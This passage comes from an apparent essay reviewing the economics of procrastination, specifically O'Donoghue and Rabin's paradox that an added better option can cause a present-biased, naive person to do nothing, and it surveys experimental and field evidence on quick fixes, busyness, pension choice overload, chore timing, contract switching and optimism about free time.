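This result for free learning does not hold with the β–δ formula that O'Donoghue and Rabin use. Under that formula, a person comparing tomorrow with the day after wants to do a worthwhile task tomorrow, so she gains nothing by delaying the learning. She delays it only if learning harms her immediately, for example by lowering her self-esteem.

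Christensen and Murooka also describe a choice with the same structure as A and B. A person would start an apprenticeship now if she knew that she lacked self-control. But she expects to be more patient next year, so she plans to go to university then and may end up with neither qualification.

*Learning About One's Self* (Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, 2022) provides evidence against O'Donoghue and Rabin's doubts about learning. Participants chose how much tedious work to do on two dates and, in the week before each, predicted their choices. They were naive at first, but they drew unbiased conclusions from their behaviour, and learning this way would eliminate their naivety in the long run. A change in the task environment did not hinder this learning.

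A person who can learn without bias may still learn too late. Asking participants for a prediction may also have prompted them to reflect, which the person Christensen and Murooka describe keeps putting off. But the experiment makes it harder to assume that people cannot carry such lessons from one situation to another.

### Quick fixes and busy people

O'Donoghue and Rabin end with conjectures about people who can improve on their work later or who have several things to do. One is that a quick fix makes a person more likely to do something but less likely to finish the job properly. Someone who spends half an hour covering a leaking roof with a tarpaulin has less reason to repair it tomorrow.

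A change to the running example shows both effects. Suppose the naive woman can do A today and replace it with B later. With the original numbers, she does A at once because it costs nothing, and she ends up with 99 instead of 0. She never switches to B, because that would add only 9 per period for a cost of 40.

If B's benefit were 36 instead of 20 and she could do only one of the tasks, she would do B immediately, for a long-run value of 284. If she can do A first, she does A today and plans to do B tomorrow. But once she has A, she loses only 25 instead of 36 by delaying B another day, so she never does B. In this case, being able to do A first reduces her long-run value from 284 to 99.

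Another conjecture is that busy people may procrastinate less, because a day off delays more of their tasks. Someone who has only her taxes to do delays only her taxes when she plays tennis instead. If she also has to paint a workbench and see to her car, a day of tennis delays all three.

The model's numbers partly support this. Suppose the naive woman has several tasks identical to B and can do one a day. With one task, waiting a day seems better to her by 7.6, and with two it still seems better by 0.04. With three, waiting seems worse by about 6.8, so she does the first task at once. With two left, waiting seems better again, and she never does either of them.

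In *How Being Busy Overcomes Procrastination and Enhances Productivity*, Stephen, Wilcox and colleagues examined 586,808 completed tasks from 28,806 users of a to-do list application. Users who had not postponed a task's deadline took an average of 12.24 days to complete it if they had other unfinished tasks on their list, and 19.44 days if they had none. When they had postponed the deadline at least once, the averages were 25.54 and 37.63 days.

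These averages agree with the conjecture, but they exaggerate the effect of being busy. After the researchers adjusted for differences between users and tasks, a typical increase in the number of unfinished tasks raised the completion rate by only about 1 per cent. The averages also leave out tasks that users never completed, which matter most for a theory of endless delay.

Stephen and colleagues attribute the pattern to guilt. They argue that a busy person who misses a deadline can blame her workload, so she feels less ashamed and returns to the task sooner. To test this, they asked 97 people to imagine being a freelance worker with either two or six tasks, and to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to procrastinate. Among those who imagined having missed a deadline, people with six tasks gave lower ratings than people with two (3.11 against 4.18). Among those who had not missed one,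 people with six tasks gave higher ratings (4.00 against 2.65). O'Donoghue and Rabin's reasoning predicts less delay among busy people in both cases, so it fits only the first result.

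## What experiments and field data show

A direct test of the paradox would offer some people an easy task, and others the same task plus a better one that takes more effort. Everyone would have many days to act and no close deadline. If O'Donoghue and Rabin are right, some people in the second group will do neither task, even though similar people in the first group do the easy one at once.

The test would also have to ask people what they expect to do, because people given more options may fail to act for other reasons, such as not knowing which option is better or getting tired of comparing them. The woman with tasks A and B has neither problem, because she has already settled on B.

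A search of the literature found no experiment of this kind. The studies that come closest each test one part of the argument.

### Pension plans with many funds

The field evidence closest to O'Donoghue and Rabin's retirement example comes from 401(k) plans, American workplace pensions that employees can pay into from their wages. In *How Much Choice is Too Much?*, Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (2003) examined the 2001 records of 793,794 employees whose plans were clients of the investment company Vanguard. The plans offered between 2 and 59 funds.

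After allowing for differences in pay, age, sex, length of service, neighbourhood wealth and plan features such as the employer's contribution, the researchers found that participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds. They estimated that about 75 per cent of employees would join a plan with two funds, and about 60 per cent a plan with 59. Few plans had more than 30 funds, so estimates above that number are less certain.

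The paradox could explain this pattern if employees with a long list of options plan to compare them carefully and keep putting it off. But the records show only who contributed, so an employee who had lost interest in the pension would look the same as one who meant to join next week.

Employers decided how many funds to offer, so plans with long lists may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. An employer might have added funds because few employees were joining. O'Donoghue and Rabin's model also does not predict that participation falls steadily as the list grows. In the model, one added option can stop a person from acting, and forty more may make no difference.

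### Other reasons for choosing nothing

Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues explain their result by choice overload, the finding that having more options can make people more likely to choose nothing or keep the default. The best-known example is an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in a Californian grocery shop. Of the shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams, 30 per cent bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at a display of 24.

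Researchers disagree about how common choice overload is. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2024), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, describe one review of 63 experiments that found an average effect of zero, and another of 99 experiments that found an effect under certain conditions, such as when options are hard to compare. They argue that the usual test misses many cases because it checks only whether people are more likely to choose nothing from the larger menu. Extra options should normally make people much less likely to choose nothing, so overload can be present even if that likelihood doesn't rise.

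They illustrate this with the jams. Of everyone who passed the small display, 12 per cent bought a jam. If each jam appeals independently to about 2 per cent of shoppers, then 38 per cent should find one they like among 24. Overload could therefore stop most of these shoppers from buying, and the usual test would not detect it as long as more than 12 per cent of all shoppers still bought something.

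In their own experiment, 1,832 people could keep $3.50 or choose an amount written out in words as an arithmetic sum. People kept the $3.50 less often with twelve sums to choose from than with one or two on average, so the usual test would probably have found no overload, but the stricter tests did. Those tests also showed that people kept the $3.50 too often with two sums, judging by their choices with one, so a single extra option may be enough to cause overload. The paradox cannot explain this result, though, because participants could not plan to choose better at a later date.

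de Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, investigated why people keep the default. Their 621 participants uncovered the sums one at a time, in an order that the researchers controlled, and could stop whenever they liked. If large menus simply put people off, they would keep the default without looking. Instead, most of the overload came from people who started looking and stopped before they found anything better. They were more likely to end up with the default if the first good sum came late, or if the earlier ones suggested that the whole set was poor. An employee who reads about several unattractive funds might give up in the same way, without any present bias.

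Decision conflict could also explain delay, even when there are only two options. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2022) revisits Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir's finding that people may defer a choice more often when they face a trade-off between two options than when they have only one. A and B present such a trade-off, so a direct test would have to distinguish people who cannot decide between them from people who have settled on B.

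Larger menus can also encourage people to act. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave 2,248 people in the UK £2.50 each, which they could keep or donate over two rounds. People gave about £0.04 more when they saw 40 charities than when they saw five, and about £0.23 more when they could support several charities instead of one. All the participants had donated at least £50 in the previous year, so they may have been unusually willing to give. The result is evidence against a general rule that long menus discourage action, but not against the paradox, because participants had to decide on the spot and could not plan to make a better donation later.

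### Adding a date instead of a task

Both present-biased and patient people may finish a task at the last minute. Heidhues and Strack (2019) point out in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* that a task may be more of a burden on some days than on others, so a patient person may wait for a better day. If people become more likely to act as the deadline approaches, an observer who sees only when they finish, and does not know how the burden varies, cannot tell whether they are present-biased or time-consistent.

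In one of their examples, the person is time-consistent, so the true β is 1, but an observer who makes the wrong assumption about how the burden varies would estimate a β between about 0.56 and 0.82. The late starts that Bisin and Hyndman saw among their students are therefore not enough to show present bias.

Freeman's comparison of one person's choices from two menus avoids this problem, and it works for chores as well as rewards. Suppose someone must do all her chores on a single day, and she would have 16 to do on day 1, 20 on day 2 or 25 on day 3. The table shows when she would do them if β = 0.7, δ = 1 and every chore is equally unpleasant.

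| Dates available | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (16 chores) and day 3 (25) | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Day 1 (16) and day 2 (20) | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| Day 2 (20) and day 3 (25) | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| All three | Day 3 | Day 1 |

If she can work only on day 1 or day 3, she works on day 1, because 25 chores on day 3 feel like 17.5 and she has only 16 to do now. If she can also work on day 2 and is naive, she waits, because 20 chores tomorrow feel like 14. On day 2 she waits again, because she would have to do 20 chores now and the 25 on day 3 still feel like 17.5. She ends up doing 25 chores on day 3, an option she rejected when the only alternative was day 1. She would have skipped day 1 only if she expected to work on day 2, so we can infer from her two choices together that she is naive.

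A sophisticated person foresees that she would not work on day 2, so she does the 16 chores right away. The extra date harms the naive person much as task B does.

In *Task completion without commitment*, Freeman and Laughren (2024) ran this test with these numbers of chores and others. Students transcribed Greek letters online, at about 75 seconds a chore, and received 25 Canadian dollars if they met all the requirements. They chose whether to work "today" or "not today" for each of many schedules, knowing that the researchers had picked one schedule at random to count. Eighty-two students finished the experiment.

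The naive pattern appeared in only about 1 per cent of 681 sets of choices. This is weak evidence against naivety, however, because few of the students wanted to delay, and people who have no present bias cannot underestimate it. When choosing between two dates, the 52 students in the main subsample chose to work today 78 per cent of the time. Even when waiting would have reduced the number of chores, they chose today 52 per cent of the time. Their estimated β was 1.54, which means they behaved as if they gave extra weight to the future.

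Other experiments with unpleasant work do find present bias. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger used the same Greek task but let people divide the chores between two dates. People left more work for the later date when they chose on the earlier date than when they chose in advance. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) compared choices workers made two days in advance with choices they made when the work was imminent. The bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. Freeman and Laughren cite a review of nine studies of this type that found an average β of 0.88, although the reviewers saw signs of modest selective reporting.

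Freeman and Laughren think the most plausible explanation for their result is that people like to get a task started. In their experiment, a student could start only by doing the whole task that day. Someone who can divide the work can start today and leave most of it for later. Like the experiment's tasks, those in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model cannot be divided, so the result is a problem for the model, at least for chores that take about half an hour.

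### Contracts that people mean to switch

Andre, Heidhues and colleagues (2026), in *Procrastination and Competition Failure*, surveyed 3,449 US consumers in May 2025 about their internet, mobile phone and streaming contracts. The consumers planned to switch provider or cancel within two months for 9 per cent of these contracts. When contacted again in July, they had carried out 39 per cent of those plans. The researchers also cite a Danish study of electricity contracts in which 9 to 36 per cent of consumers, depending on the experimental group, planned to switch within three months, but only 3 to 4 per cent did.

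In May the researchers also described an imaginary agency that would handle the whole switch, and asked what fee people would pay to use it in two months' time. The median was $20 for internet contracts and less for the others, which suggests that people did not think switching was very burdensome. The researchers then asked whether people would use the agency immediately, for the same fee plus a fifth of the extra savings from the first two months. This was a good offer for anyone whose chance of switching on their own was below about 80 per cent.

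People accepted the offer for only 23 per cent of the contracts they planned to switch. They went on to switch just 44 per cent of the rest themselves.

This closely resembles the choice between A and B. Switching unaided takes more effort than using the agency but saves the fee. Many people refused the agency's help because they expected to switch on their own, and then did not. But the agency did not exist, and everyone in the survey could switch unaided, so the survey cannot show whether people would have accepted the help if they had no other way to switch. People may also have forgotten their plans or underestimated the trouble involved, and Andre and colleagues accept that either mistake would lead to similar behaviour.

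In their model, the option of switching can leave such customers worse off. A naive customer who expects to switch soon gives little thought to a contract's long-run price, so firms have little reason to lower it. She then stays and keeps paying the high price. If she could not switch later, she would compare long-run prices from the start, and firms would have to compete on them.

Answers to another question in the survey fit this account. People chose between two equally good providers, one of which offered three free months but had a regular price 33 per cent higher. When they could cancel at any time, 52 per cent chose the more expensive provider, compared with only 12 per cent when the contract tied them in for two years.

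### Naivety, habit and optimism

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's theory, a naive person puts off an unpleasant task at least as long as a sophisticated person with the same preferences. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, tested this with students who had to put letters into envelopes on one of three Tuesdays. The job was 20 letters on the first date, 35 on the second and 60 on the third, but the pay was always £8. The researchers identified present-biased students from their choices between sums of money. They classified those who said they tend to delay things as sophisticated and the others as naive.

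The naive students finished earlier. Of the 18 in this group, 72 per cent did the job on the first date, compared with 39 per cent of the 31 sophisticated students. Cerrone and Lades suggest that the reason may be habit, since people who often procrastinate may know that they do and still find it hard to stop. Of the sophisticated students, 97 per cent reported having procrastinated in the past, compared with 56 per cent of the naive ones.

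The groups are small, and a student who says she does not delay things may be right. The job also gave many students little reason to wait. If only the number of letters matters and δ is close to 1, a person prefers 35 letters next week to 20 now only if her β is below about 0.57. The average β was 0.75 among the naive students and 0.65 among the sophisticated ones. The sophisticated students may therefore have delayed more because their bias was stronger, whether or not they knew about it.

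People may also put things off because they wrongly expect to have more free time later. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) compared this explanation with present bias in a two-week experiment. Each week, participants decided in the morning how to divide a set of tasks between later that day and a date two days away. They could change the division that evening unless they had committed to the morning's plan, which required doing extra tasks. Before the second week, the researchers told some participants how much work they had put off and how badly they had predicted their own bedtimes.

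Someone who has been too optimistic about her free time should plan differently after seeing this record. A present-biased person already knows how busy she will be, so the record should not change how she divides the work. But she may learn from it that she needs commitment. The experiment found both effects. Among people who had put work off in the first week, those who saw their record put off less in the second and were more willing to pay for commitment.

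The researchers compared each of these people with a similar participant who had not seen a record. They attributed the inconsistency to optimism in 39 per cent of cases, to present bias in 25 per cent and to both in 21 per cent. The other 15 per cent fitted neither explanation. These shares are rough, because each person's classification depends on a comparison with only one other participant.

Optimism about time could produce the paradox even without present bias. Suppose the woman with tasks A and B has β = 1, but always believes that she will be less busy tomorrow and that B will cost her 20 instead of 40. Doing B today is worth 140 to her, and doing it tomorrow seems to be worth 0.9 × (180 − 20) = 144. A is worth only 99. If she is just as busy every day and never corrects her belief, she will do neither task. A direct test would therefore also have to measure how much time people expect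 to have.
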